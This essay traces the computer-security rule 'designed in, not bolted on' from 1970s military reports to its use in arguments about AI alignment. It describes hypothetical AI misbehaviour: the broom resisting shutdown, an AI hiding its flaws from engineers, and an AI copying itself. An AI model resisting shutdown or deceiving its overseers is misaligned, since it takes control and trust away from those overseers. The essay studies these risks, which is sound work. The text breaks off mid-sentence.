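# "Security must be designed in, not bolted on" and its use as an argument about AI alignment

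## The rule in computer security, from 1970 to today

"Security must be designed in, not bolted on" is a rule of thumb in computer security. It means that if a system is built without attackers in mind, nobody can make it secure by adding protections later. A protection added later is called a retrofit or, in official language, "add-on security". The rule goes back to studies for the US military in the early 1970s. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, applied it to AI alignment.

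An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text and gains most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, for example with human feedback or reinforcement learning. Developers do most of their alignment work in post-training, so anyone who accepts the adage may suspect that current alignment work is a retrofit. How justified that suspicion is depends first on what the adage means and how well it has held for ordinary software.

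### Four claims in one sentence

The adage combines four claims, and each can be true or false without the others:

- Engineers should start early, because a decision about security costs less and achieves more at the beginning of a project than at the end.
- Security depends on the whole system. An attacker picks the route, so a strong protection in one place is worth little if a weak part elsewhere leads to the same data.
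- Security needs authority inside the project: someone who answers for it must be able to change the design, hold back a release or refuse a feature.
- Patching does not converge on a secure system. Engineers who find and close holes one at a time do not arrive at a system without holes.

A team may hire security staff on the first day and ignore all their advice, and a rebuild ten years later may cover the whole system. The military texts are mainly about the whole system and patching, while people who repeat the adage today often mean only that security work should start early.

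### Shared mainframes and the first reports

Early computers ran one user's program after another. Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, put several users' programs and data into main memory at once, and the users sat at terminals out of sight of the operators. Universities could accept this, but the armed forces could not, because their users held different security clearances and one of them might be a spy (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computing conference that the operating system had to treat every user's program as hostile. In the same period, a defence contractor proposed to sell time on a mainframe it was using for a classified aircraft. Ware (1987) recalled in *Computer Security Policy Issues* that the plan involved some 1,500 commercial terminals in unprotected areas. The Department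 of Defense found that it had no policy for such a case.

Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation then chaired a task force on the problem. Its first conclusion, in the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), was that providing satisfactory security controls is "in itself a system design problem" that requires a combination of hardware, software, physical, personnel and administrative safeguards. The task force thought existing technology could protect a closed system with cleared users and guarded terminals, but not an open one. It wanted designers to install controls "before the fact and as an integral part of the system". But it also asked for research into what could be done with equipment the government already owned, so it did not rule out retrofits.

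Two years later, a panel commissioned by the Air Force made the point more strongly. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) stated, "Unless security is designed into a system from its inception ..." It explained that the designers of existing systems had built controls to contain accidents and had never imagined a deliberate attacker. With no model of what security required, nobody could tell where in the operating system a control was necessary, or whether every such place had one. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) also described the mistake of assuming that a time-sharing system is secure because it already has to protect its users from one another's buggy programs.

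Anderson's panel estimated what an existing system would cost to improve, and what a malicious user would then have to spend to break into it:

| Treatment of the existing system | Cost per system | Cost to penetrate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Reimplement selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign and reimplement everything | $10 million | blocked |

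These are estimates, but the figures for repair drew on a real case. After a successful break-in exercise, engineers had made more than 250 changes to a large operating system, which took 10 to 15 man-years. A second exercise broke the repaired system in less than one man-week. The panel called patching futile for systems that must keep users of different clearances apart. It left open the option of reimplementing selected parts, but without any guarantee of success. So even in 1972, how deeply a system was changed mattered at least as much as when the change was made.

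Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had commissioned the Anderson study, took the argument to a wider military readership. In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) reported that a laboratory experiment had shown it to be "much easier to introduce the kernel concept into an initial design" than "to retrofit it later". (A security kernel is a small core of the system that controls all access to information.) His claim is milder than the one in the Anderson study, since he called retrofitting harder but did not call it hopeless.

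The two texts are not independent, because the panel took the idea of the security kernel from Schell, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. By 1979, Schell had managed the Air Force's computer security programme for several years, and his article that year protested against its termination. But the break-ins he described were real, and other specialists came to share his view. Ware wrote that by the 1980s there was general agreement that "security could not be retrofitted" and that manufacturers would have to redo their operating systems.

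By 1988, bolted-on security had an official name, "add-on security", which the National Computer Security Center's *Glossary of Computer Security Terms* (1988) defines as "the retrofitting of protection mechanisms, implemented by hardware or software". Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, credits the term to an older federal publication, specifies that the retrofitting happens after the system has become operational, and contrasts it with "baked-in security".

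The first use of "bolted on" is unknown. Anderson and Schell wrote of retrofits and add-ons. In *Security Mechanisms for the Internet* (2003), a guide for internet protocol designers, Bellovin and colleagues warned that security can rarely be bolted on later. The cryptographer Peter Gutmann used the phrase in a text that grew out of his thesis and may predate that guide. By October 2007 the phrase was common enough to appear in a reader's letter published by Nextgov, *Security must be designed into systems*.

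### Why retrofits fail

Suppose that engineers add a password check to a time-shared computer. The check compares the typed password with a list stored in a file and rejects anyone whose password doesn't match. It works when tested at the login prompt. But the operating system also has an older printing service that prints any file a user names, including the password list. A user with the lowest privileges prints the list, reads everyone's passwords, and logs in as someone else, and the check accepts the login because the password is correct.

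Schell and his "tiger team", testers who worked from ordinary accounts, did this on an IBM 370 that held confidential Air Force procurement data, and the theft left no trace on the computer.

Engineers could make the printing service refuse that one file, but any other service that can copy, display or back up a file would need the same repair. On the Pentagon's GCOS system, the tiger team found that the password check itself copied part of the list into main memory and left it where a user could print it. To close every route, the engineers would need a complete list of the ways data can leave storage, which the original designers had no reason to draw up.

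Anderson's remedy was to put the check underneath all the services, in a single mechanism that examines every reference to data or programs. Nobody must be able to tamper with this mechanism, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. GCOS was too large to meet the last requirement, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions in the operating system and its supporting software. It also suspended the hardware's memory checks while most of its own code was running.

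The parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold later became known as the trusted computing base. In the password example, these include the login check, the printing service and every other program that can read any file. Much of the work of securing a system is making this set smaller. The laboratory kernel that Schell described, built for a minicomputer in 1974, had only about 1,000 instructions. A tiger team tried to break it and failed, although by Schell's standards a failed attack shows very little.

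He insisted on that point because of what he called the "penetrate and patch treadmill", in which testers break into a system, engineers fix the holes, and the cycle starts again. Honeywell corrected every flaw that the tiger team had reported in its Multics system, but the team broke in again through a hole that the corrections had created. New testers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could. An attacker needed only one hole, so the defender had to find them all. Anderson had already observed that when a tiger team failed to break in, the system's security was still unknown.

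Multics only partly fits the rule. It had the best security design of any system the team had met, but that design was not enough to make it secure. To gain speed, programmers had taken a shortcut that let a user change a request after the system had checked it but before the system executed it. Engineers later modified Multics to make all the checks that a security kernel requires. This reduced performance by less than 1 percent, and the Pentagon used the result. Schell did not count it as a true kernel, because the controls remained scattered through the system, but the retrofit was useful.

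There is less early evidence about authority inside the project. Advocates of one command and control system promised that it would be secure because the contract required it. The evaluators found so many deep flaws that they declared it "insecurable". Schell complained more generally that policy offices could approve security mechanisms without being liable for any breach that followed. This is one officer's account of one bureaucracy, but it suggests how a project can have a security requirement from its first day and nobody with the power to enforce it.

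### The rule against software's record

People who urge an early start often appeal to cost. The reader whose letter Nextgov printed wrote that costs "skyrocket" when vulnerabilities are found late in a project. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, tested the general form of this belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. They counted a delay as harmful only if resolving an issue in a later phase took more effort than in all the earlier phases combined. A lower threshold would have changed little, because in the great majority of their results the time to resolve an issue showed no significant increase at all. Nearly every citation they found for the belief traced back to a single 1981 book and related works, with data from the 1970s, when programmers still used punched cards.

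That finding seriously weakens the usual cost argument, but it bears on only part of the adage. The study covered software issues in general and did not treat security separately. All 171 teams used one development method, which is promoted by the employer of two of the study's authors, and disciplined teams may avoid the worst late repairs. The study also measured the effort of fixing known problems, so it does not address the tiger teams' lesson about holes that nobody had found. One older case that Menzies and colleagues cite even favours early design. In a missile defence system with a million lines of code, the cost of fixes rose only slowly over the project, and the software economist Barry Boehm credited a process that had removed the architectural risks early.

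The best figures on patching come from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Many of its security holes were memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. C and C++ permit such flaws, while languages such as Rust and Kotlin prevent nearly all of them. Around 2019 the Android team began moving new development to the safer languages and left most of the old code alone except for bug fixes. Google (2024) reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, while most of the code was still in the unsafe languages. The number of these flaws also fell, to a projected 36 for 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) put their share for 2025 below 20%.

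Google's explanation is that people find and fix flaws over time, so older code has fewer of them. If the average flaw survives for λ years, the fraction still present after *t* years is e^(−t/λ). Google assumed an average of 2.5 years in a simulation. At that rate, five-year-old code retains e^(−2), or about 13.5%, of its original flaws, so its flaw density is 7.4 times lower than that of new code. Lifetimes from a wider study of open-source software give a factor of 3.4.

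So patching did converge, in a sense, once developers began adding fewer new flaws. Engineers in the 1970s had written their patches in the same kind of code that had produced the holes. However, exponential decay never reaches zero, and an attacker may need only one remaining flaw. The Android figures also count against a literal reading of "from its inception". Android was already an established product in 2019, and Google designed safety into each new part and let the old code age, rewriting little of it.

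Vander Stoep estimated that Android's new Rust code had 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, against about 1,000 in its older C and C++ code. The Rust figure rests on one flaw in roughly five million lines, so the exact ratio means little, but at the old rate those lines would have contained about 5,000 flaws. Engineers caught the one flaw before release. Protections around faulty code were still useful, since the guard pages that Android's memory allocator places around certain blocks of memory would have made the flaw harmless anyway.

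HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, is a harder case for the adage because it took an existing aircraft, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, and secured its software against attack. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a flight from Mesa, Arizona, in February 2017, on which the helicopter flew its whole course autonomously and the safety pilot never touched the controls. The software was meant to protect the helicopter from cyber attacks in mid-flight.

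In the retrofit Fisher describes in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the engineers used seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that it behaves as its specification requires. They rewrote the security-critical code using similar mathematical methods and put everything else into isolated "legacy" partitions so they did not have to rebuild it. This made it possible to prove properties of the whole system, including that it would resist malformed or unauthenticated messages and act on authenticated ones.

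The HACMS work contradicts Anderson's sentence about retrofits, taken literally, but fits his explanation rather well. The HACMS engineers changed what the existing software ran on and made the trusted computing base small enough for proof, rather than adding a check beside the software and hoping that it covered every route. This is close to the selective reimplementation that Anderson's panel had wanted to investigate. It also depended on a kernel that its builders had designed for verification, and on engineers who could identify which functions of a helicopter were critical.

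*When to bolt on the security afterwards* (2007), a post on the Financial Cryptography blog, proposed designing security in first when it is the product's mission, and otherwise adding it later. A payment system without security is only an accounting system, so it fails at its purpose, while a wireless network still works as a network without security. The post quoted Gutmann, who wrote that designers must consider security in every aspect of a design, since "it's very difficult to bolt on security afterwards", and remarked that he then spent much of the chapter showing how difficult it is to design security in from the start.

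One commenter added that new products in new markets may do better with a prototype that has little security. The first hypertext viewers, for example, did not need the security that a modern web browser needs. He made an exception for technical standards, to which he said nobody should retrofit security, and gave wireless networks as an example. Their first encryption scheme, WEP, proved breakable, and its replacement, WPA, had to run on equipment that people had already bought.

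## Yudkowsky's argument that alignment must be built in

The engineers who replaced WEP knew that attackers could break it. An AI developer who simply wants a system to do as intended may have no attacker in view, so it isn't obvious why a rule from computer security should apply. Yudkowsky gave his answer in two fictional dialogues of November 2017, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* and its sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group he co-founded, which studies the risks of advanced AI.) A security professional called Coral explains her work to Amber, a philanthropist who keeps hoping for a cheaper solution. They talk mostly about ordinary software, and Yudkowsky steps out of the story only briefly to discuss AI. Taken together, the dialogues make this argument:

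1. A failure that chance would never trigger can become likely once something searches for it, and the search need not come from an enemy.
2. A safeguard added against one imagined failure rests on assumptions of its own, and a single fault can defeat several such safeguards together.
3. A powerful AI searches for ways to reach its goals, so it puts its own design, and any safeguards around it, under this kind of pressure.
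4. A system withstands the pressure only if its builders design all of it to do so, which takes extra time and people with authority.

If all four premises hold, developers cannot build a powerful AI first and align it afterwards.

### Searches find what chance would miss

Coral imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, which gives 2^8000, or roughly 10^2400, possible inputs. Even if 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, their share of the total is only 10^100 / 10^2400 = 10^−2300. A tester who tried a billion random inputs per second would wait about 10^2300 / 10^9 = 10^2291 seconds for the first failure, while the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

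An attacker who understands a program chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about alignment, gives an example. A program guards a 20-character password and replies only "Yep" or "Nope", and its builder has proved mathematically that it can send no other reply. But the program compares a guess with the real password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. By timing the replies, an attacker can work out the first character, then each later character in turn. If the password consists of lower-case letters, there are 26^20, or about 2 × 10^28, possible passwords, but the attacker has to test at most 26 letters in each of 20 positions, or 520 cases. Timing each case a million times to average out network delays would still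 take only 520 million tries.

Amber concludes that security is hard because the programmer faces a clever adversary. Coral calls this almost right, but attributes the difficulty to optimization, meaning any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes and so drives a system into states its designers never considered. This extends the argument beyond computer security, since an optimization process need not be hostile.

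MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk by its then executive director Nate Soares, describes a real experiment in which two researchers, Bird and Layzell, tried to produce a circuit that oscillates. They used a genetic algorithm, which varies designs and keeps the most successful ones. The resulting circuit used tracks on the circuit board as a radio, picked up an oscillating signal from the test equipment and played it back, without using the capacitor they had supplied. The algorithm was simple and had no opponent, but it found a solution the researchers hadn't imagined. This case shows that optimization pressure can produce surprises without malice, but not how often such surprises occur or cause harm.

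### Seven hidden keys and one hash

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier uses "security mindset" for the habit of thinking about how things can be made to fail. When he once opened a toy ant farm and found a card for ordering live ants by post, his friend was surprised that anyone could get ants in the mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address he gave it. Yudkowsky splits this mindset into two skills. The easier one, ordinary paranoia, is imagining particular attacks and blocking each of them. The harder one is distrusting one's own assumptions about why the system is safe.

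Coral illustrates the difference with a file of passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will read the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the computer. Amber likes this, because a thief now has to steal two things. Coral asks whether seven keys in seven places would be even better, and Amber feels this would be silly but can't say why.

This is because the thefts are not independent. If they were, an attacker with a 10% chance of finding each key would find all seven only once in ten million attempts. But an attacker who can read the whole disk gets every key at once. If there is a 5% chance that the system has a bug allowing this, the risk is at least 5%, however many keys the programmer adds. Each hiding place also needs new code, which may contain such a bug.

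Coral's solution is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A one-way hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to perform and practically impossible to reverse. At login, the computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the file can't log in by typing what it contains. On the time-shared computers of the 1970s, the user who printed the password list would have got only hashes. The programmer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file.

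Coral would still protect the file, in case the hash turns out to be breakable. She would also add a random string to each password before hashing it, which defeats tables of common passwords that attackers have hashed in advance. She accepts several layers of defence, provided that one of them is meant to hold by itself. She says an intern at the National Security Agency would need one afternoon to break twenty amateur ciphers applied in sequence. Arbital cites Enigma, the German cipher machine, as a case where an extra layer did damage. Its designers added a part that sent each letter back through the wheels a second time. This scrambled the text further, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, which helped the codebreakers.

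To find hidden assumptions, Coral suggests writing down a system's safety story, the chain of factual assumptions behind the belief that it is safe. The statements should be neutral facts, so "nobody can guess the password" won't do, and neither will "the password is hard enough to guess". She wants something like these two statements:

- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as a random pick from 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15, possibilities.
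- No attacker can make more than a trillion guesses.

Together they give the attacker a chance of at most 10^12 / 2^50, or about 0.1%. Coral then asks why anyone should believe the limit of a trillion guesses. Perhaps the system accepts one guess per second on each connection, and the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections and less than a month. That allows at most about 780 billion guesses, which is under the limit.

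The exercise also shows that the original story, though its arithmetic is correct, depends on every guess going through the login page. An attacker who has stolen the hashes can test guesses on other machines, where the limit of one per second doesn't apply. At a billion guesses per second, trying all 2^50 possibilities would take 13 days.

### The step to AI

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He was discussing how to monitor an AGI that might improve itself overnight while nobody was watching, and the other person thought such rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that safety should not depend on anyone's guess about the speed. He said the system should measure its own improvement and, if it exceeds a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked the result.

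He applies the same reasoning to new capabilities, arguing that the AGI should wait for an operator's approval before using one. If the operator instead monitors the system and stops it when something goes wrong, safety depends on the assumption that the operator will react in time. Requiring approval removes that assumption, much as hashing passwords removes the assumption that attackers can't read the password file.

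Both proposals rest on a more general rule that developers should never run a search that would harm them if it succeeded. Yudkowsky argues that if an AGI would hurt people once it gained unlimited power, it is already in some sense trying to hurt them and fails only because it lacks the ability. Adding safeguards so that the search finds nothing is like hiding seven keys. Under Arbital's version of the rule, the "Omni Test", an AI fails if it would hurt us if it knew everything and could do anything. The article compares a failed test to a space probe whose software would crash if the planets lined up. Engineers would fix the bug without calculating the odds, because the software isn't supposed to crash.

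Soares uses the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia* to explain why an AI might run a harmful search without any malice. The broom's score is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and the broom chooses whatever action gives the highest expected score. When the cauldron is 99.9% certain to be full, another bucket may still raise that probability a little, so the broom keeps pouring and floods the workshop. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since being switched off would lower the expected score.

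The obvious retrofit is a suspend button. The developer changes the score so that once someone presses the button, the broom gets 1 for being suspended. But the broom now has an interest in the button. It will try to get it pressed, or to prevent that, depending on which goal is easier to reach. The developer can cancel this interest with a correction, θ:

- With the button off, the score is U_normal.
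- With the button on, the score is U_suspend + θ, where θ = max E[U_normal] − max E[U_suspend].

Here E is the expected score, and the maximum is over the actions open to the broom. If the best plan for the cauldron has an expected score of 0.999 and suspension scores 1, then θ is −0.001, and both settings of the button are worth 0.999. The broom no longer gains anything by influencing the button, but it also gains nothing by keeping the button working. It behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, and will accept a software update that deletes the button or build a helper that ignores it. When Soares gave the talk, he knew of no formula that avoided all these problems.

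This example supports the adage more directly than the password stories do, because each repair to the broom creates the next problem. But it applies to an agent that maximizes a fixed score, and developers would need separate evidence that a given AI system works that way.

Yudkowsky offers a first attempt at a safety story about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its errors. In this story, gradient descent can only produce networks with certain properties, and no network with those properties would work out how to kill its programmers. He admits that even this is too vague and still describes what he wants to happen, and he doesn't claim to have found an equivalent of the one-way hash for AI. He also leaves open when developers should instil good aims. Neither dialogue discusses language models, and the rule against harmful searches applies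 to what a finished system looks for, whichever stage of training produced it.

### The merchant drones

In the sequel, Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build merchant drones. The drones will fly around poor countries buying and selling goods, using machine learning to set prices. The company's head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a prototype and a small pilot market. When Amber worries that someone might trick the drones into handing over money, he replies that of course nobody will program them to give money to just anyone.

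Amber asks Coral to help add some security. Coral answers that robustness is not something you can "bolt onto software as an afterthought". Amber suggests spending a couple of days adding password protection to the services exposed to the internet. Coral says this misses most of the problem, because the builders must make everything an attacker can reach robust, then everything those parts interact with, and so on through the system. They must also give up features. OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, does less than a tenth of what the popular Ubuntu does, because its developers can't review more code than that to their standard.

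The HACMS helicopter partly bears her out, because securing its existing software took a kernel designed for proof.

Coral would accept a plan that leaves some of the security work for later if it states what that work is and when it must be finished. She is stricter about who is in charge, and to build a secure operating system she would want three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. She thinks the drone company also needs someone with security mindset who is at least a cofounder and is trusted by the others. An adviser sent by the investors would have to win an argument for every restriction on a convenient feature, and would soon run out of influence.

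Coral also estimates that a secure version of a novel project takes at least 50% longer or two more years, whichever is less. She calls this a very optimistic lower bound. Amber fears that a less careful competitor will get to market first, and the only remedy Coral offers is a large advantage in resources.

Amber then argues that raising the project's chance of success from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000:1. Good advice, tactfully given, might improve those odds fivefold to 200,000:1, which raises his chance from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement would raise another project's chance from 15% to 47%, because its odds would go from 15:85 to 75:85. This is the "logistic success curve" of the title, and it explains why Coral thinks late advice is wasted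 on a project with bad foundations.

Yudkowsky invented all these figures, as well as Topaz, who lacks even ordinary paranoia. The story makes clear what he believes about authority and delay, but it isn't evidence that real projects behave this way. His argument depends on all four claims in the adage, although by starting early he mainly means having the right plan and the right people from the beginning.

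Yudkowsky also limits the argument. Coral says that fixing bugs as they appear is probably the better use of resources when failure destroys nothing important, as with an offline product that handles no money or valuable data and can't injure anyone. She adds that recognizing such a product takes some security mindset. She also thinks shallow defences, such as rejecting the password "password", are often good ideas, as long as security depends mostly on something else. MIRI would not put advanced AI among the harmless products. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research scientists predict an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

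### Other versions of the argument

Soares puts more weight on an early start than Yudkowsky does. He argues that some directions in AI research may lead to systems that are much easier to align than others, so alignment research has to come early enough to influence which direction the field takes. He also compares advanced AI to a space probe, which engineers can repair from the ground only if the antenna, the receiver and the code that installs updates all work. He argues that developers can't rely on patching an AI because the flaw may be in the part that accepts patches. His argument doesn't depend on the claim about authority, since he thinks even well-intentioned developers currently lack the necessary knowledge.

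The Arbital article relies mainly on the claim that patching does not converge, and explains it by comparing cryptography with bridge-building. An engineer has to find a bridge design that stays up, while a cryptographer has to find a design that survives every attack an opponent can think of. No number of failed attacks can prove that a design meets this standard, which is why Schell was unimpressed when a tiger team failed to break in. The comparison slightly understates the engineer's task, since a bridge has to survive every storm, but storms, unlike attackers, don't look for weak points. The argument also depends on the claim about the whole system, because an attacker can bypass a strong defense. The article shares so many examples with the dialogues that it hardly counts as independent support.

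A security practitioner who writes as elspood gave more independent testimony in *Security Mindset* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong that drew on more than twenty years of attacking and defending software for a living. Its first lesson, "Alignment Won't Happen By Accident", is that a system will have any failure mode its designers did not deliberately exclude. elspood used to ask developers to think of at least three ways to abuse every new feature, such as placing an order for −$100, which might trigger a refund.

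In the post, elspood describes testing one organization's website every year and finding the same hole, which let an attacker run code in visitors' browsers. Each time, the developers patched the latest attack with a more complicated filter instead of encoding the page's output correctly for the place where it appeared, which would have solved the problem. But elspood also recalls that the industry needed many failures of this kind before it understood the right solution. Patching can therefore teach engineers what to build, but elspood worries that the first serious failure of an advanced AI may leave no chance to learn.

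Authority matters even more in elspood's account, where the best predictor of a company's rate of security defects was how strongly its leaders supported and rewarded security work. One employer threatened to fire any developer who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it. This is one person's recollection without published figures, but it comes from real companies, unlike the story of Mr. Topaz. elspood also found ways to make it impossible for developers to introduce about 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications. That fits Android's experience with Rust and counts against Coral's remark that no programming language will ever make it even slightly difficult to write bad programs.

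Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, reached a similar conclusion on different grounds. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said of human values, "I think we will have to build in these value functions." Without them, he said, a household robot might cook the cat to feed hungry children when the fridge is empty. In an essay for Edge, he proposed that the field change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values.

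Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, called the phrase "making AI safe" a "conceptual trap" because it suggests that AI systems simply arrive, like an alien spaceship, and that safety researchers must then deal with them. He wants developers to build systems that are safe by construction. In one approach, the assistance game, a machine must serve a person's interests but starts out uncertain what they are. It therefore has reason to defer to the person, to leave things alone when in doubt, and to let the person switch it off.

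Russell relies most on the claim about the whole system, because he objects to building on a black box that nobody can analyse. His argument would stand even if patching removed most faults, since developers still couldn't say with high confidence that the rest of the system was safe. He also wants regulators outside the project to forbid certain behaviour, such as a system copying itself without permission, and to require developers to prove compliance in advance.

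Russell was less certain than Yudkowsky about what happens as systems become more capable. In 2015 he told Quanta Magazine that he didn't know whether a well-behaved system would stay that way as it became more intelligent, or would need ever more exact values. By 2024 researchers had a program that could play assistance games in Minecraft by working out what a player was building and helping, but he said the approach was still some distance from replacing ChatGPT or Gemini.

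## Objections to the argument, and the replies

The first objections came from readers of the second dialogue, who mostly disputed its account of software. Later critics were more willing to accept that account but denied that training an AI resembles defending a computer.

### Companies that learned security late

A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* called the software analogy weak and offered PayPal as a counterexample. According to the commenter, PayPal's founders had no idea at first that they would have to deal with fraud, yet the company succeeded largely because it became good at fighting it. The commenter also cited the investor Paul Graham, who in 2005 advised startups to ignore heavy-duty security at first. Graham admitted that adding something like scalability later is a pain, but thought it worse for a first version to be too big and rigid to become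 something users want.

PayPal is an awkward case for Coral because she excuses late bug-fixing only for products that, among other things, handle no money. But she also asks Amber whether the drones carry a limited amount of cash, whether the company could reimburse every customer for a day's losses, and whether anyone checks paper receipts daily so that a problem would be caught in time. A payment company can meet conditions like these, since it can measure its loss from each fraud and survive most of them. Another commenter, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, thought companies may reasonably accept a tolerable yearly loss and skip the elaborate precautions that security experts want. Someone replied that small holes can unexpectedly grow. PayPal's experience therefore applies to AI only if early failures are small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from.

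Another comment described a medical-equipment company that became competent at security late. It made one of its own developers head of security and sent him to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants' work and hire real specialists. At another company, the security staff grew tired of having no influence and quit. Both anecdotes support Coral's point about authority, but the first counts against her belief that a project is doomed unless someone with security mindset leads it from the start. However, she says this only of projects as hard as a new secure operating system.

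The long comment also argued that not everything an attacker can reach has to be robust. Qubes, a desktop operating system, runs programs in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers that each have their own operating system. A program called a hypervisor keeps the machines apart, so an attacker who takes over the web browser does not automatically get the user's bank records. Roughly, the builders need a correct hypervisor instead of a correct operating system, which makes the trusted computing base much smaller.

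In reply, a reader pointed out that Qubes does what Coral recommends. Its designers made isolation their top priority before they wrote any code, accepted limits on graphics and convenience, and had security experts in charge. *Security through Distrusting* (Rutkowska, 2017), a talk for the Qubes project, described trust as harmful. The reader added that isolation has gaps: virtual machines can leak information to one another through timing, attackers occasionally break out of the hypervisor, and nothing protects data inside a program that an attacker has taken over. Qubes contradicts Coral's claim that every part must be robust, but supports her claims that security should be designed in early and that security experts should have authority over the design.

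The same exchange produced a counterexample that is harder to answer, Apple's iOS. The commenter who offered it had never expected iOS to become as secure as it did, because convenience tends to win when it conflicts with security. Schneier (2013), in *How Apple Continues to Make Security Invisible*, had already credited Apple with handling security well after "a rocky start". Apple's low market share had long helped protect it by making its products less attractive to attackers. Apple shows that an organization can learn to handle security well late in its history. It is weaker evidence that security can be added to an existing system, because Apple makes both the phone and its software and can replace deep parts of either in a new model.

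Coral's odds of 1,000,000:1 against Mr. Topaz also drew criticism. In the long comment, a reader asked whether she could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once, and noted that doubting one's own model is part of security mindset. Suppose there is a 1% chance that she misunderstands projects like his, and that he has a 10% chance of success if she does. His overall chance is then about 0.1%, a thousand times what she gives him. That is still low, but raising it fivefold would add 0.4 percentage points, which might justify spending an afternoon advising him.

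### Adding terms to the objective

In a 2019 debate about AI with Stuart Russell and others, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that one would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way of adding new terms to an AI's objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. On this view, retrofitting an AI would be ordinary maintenance.

Ben Pace replied in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) that fixing flaws after they cause trouble works only if nothing powerful exploits them first. The owner of ordinary software can often wait until a bug causes trouble and then fix it. In a government computer system, however, an adversary may already be inside and acting by the time anyone notices the flaw. Pace argued that AI research is unusual because the product may itself become the adversary. He extended Russell's comparison with bridge-building by imagining a slightly faulty bridge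 that looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers, and waits until it can bring itself down all at once.

A further difficulty with LeCun's proposal is that the correction θ in Soares's broom example was a new term of the kind he proposes, and it did not protect the suspend button. Developers would have to design in advance at least the mechanism for changing the objective.

Pace thought LeCun's main disagreement was his belief that nobody can usefully discuss the design of a safe AGI before knowing how to build one. Amber raises the same problem in the dialogue when she doubts that anyone can plan security for drones that don't exist yet. Coral answers that all startups' business plans turn out to be wrong, but that writing one down exposes its assumptions and shows which results should cause concern. This is a good reason to plan early, but it doesn't show that early plans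 for AI will contain much that is useful.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, responded to Pace with a list of ways in which the problem might never arise or might not need a security solution:

- The problem may be too hard, in which case people could agree not to build powerful AI, or to build only certain types.
- AI systems may become very capable without having explicit goals.
- People may become more capable along with their AI systems, so that no system is ever far more powerful than they are.
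- Developers may align a system slightly smarter than themselves, which then helps to align its successor, and so on.
- "Band-aid" fixes may turn out to be enough.

Shah disliked the last argument because it is unclear what counts as a band-aid, and he was confident that band-aids would fail under some meanings of the word. He also agreed that any plan for powerful AI needs some security-like thinking. For example, if developers rely on a detector to stop an adversary from arising, the detector must almost never fail. But nothing is trying to defeat the detector at that stage, so it has to handle rare accidents, not attacks.

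A defender of MIRI's position answered that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating an adversary, and sees security mindset as the way to do so. Shah accepted this, but they still disagreed about how hard that would be. Shah expected AI systems to absorb common sense and human caution, and to be uncertain about their goals. An extreme state of the world is good for only a few possible goals, so an uncertain system would have reason to avoid it. He also hoped that developers would see failures short of catastrophe and learn from them. But he assumed that AI would improve gradually, and said he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump.

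### A method that works 99% of the time

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, criticised the comparison with security more directly in 2023. He argued that a security defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. In his view, gradient descent does not adapt to defeat a training method, so a method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time would be very close to a full solution.

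How close depends on how many systems developers train and on whether their failures are independent. If each system has a 99% chance of being aligned, the chance that all of them are is 0.99^n:

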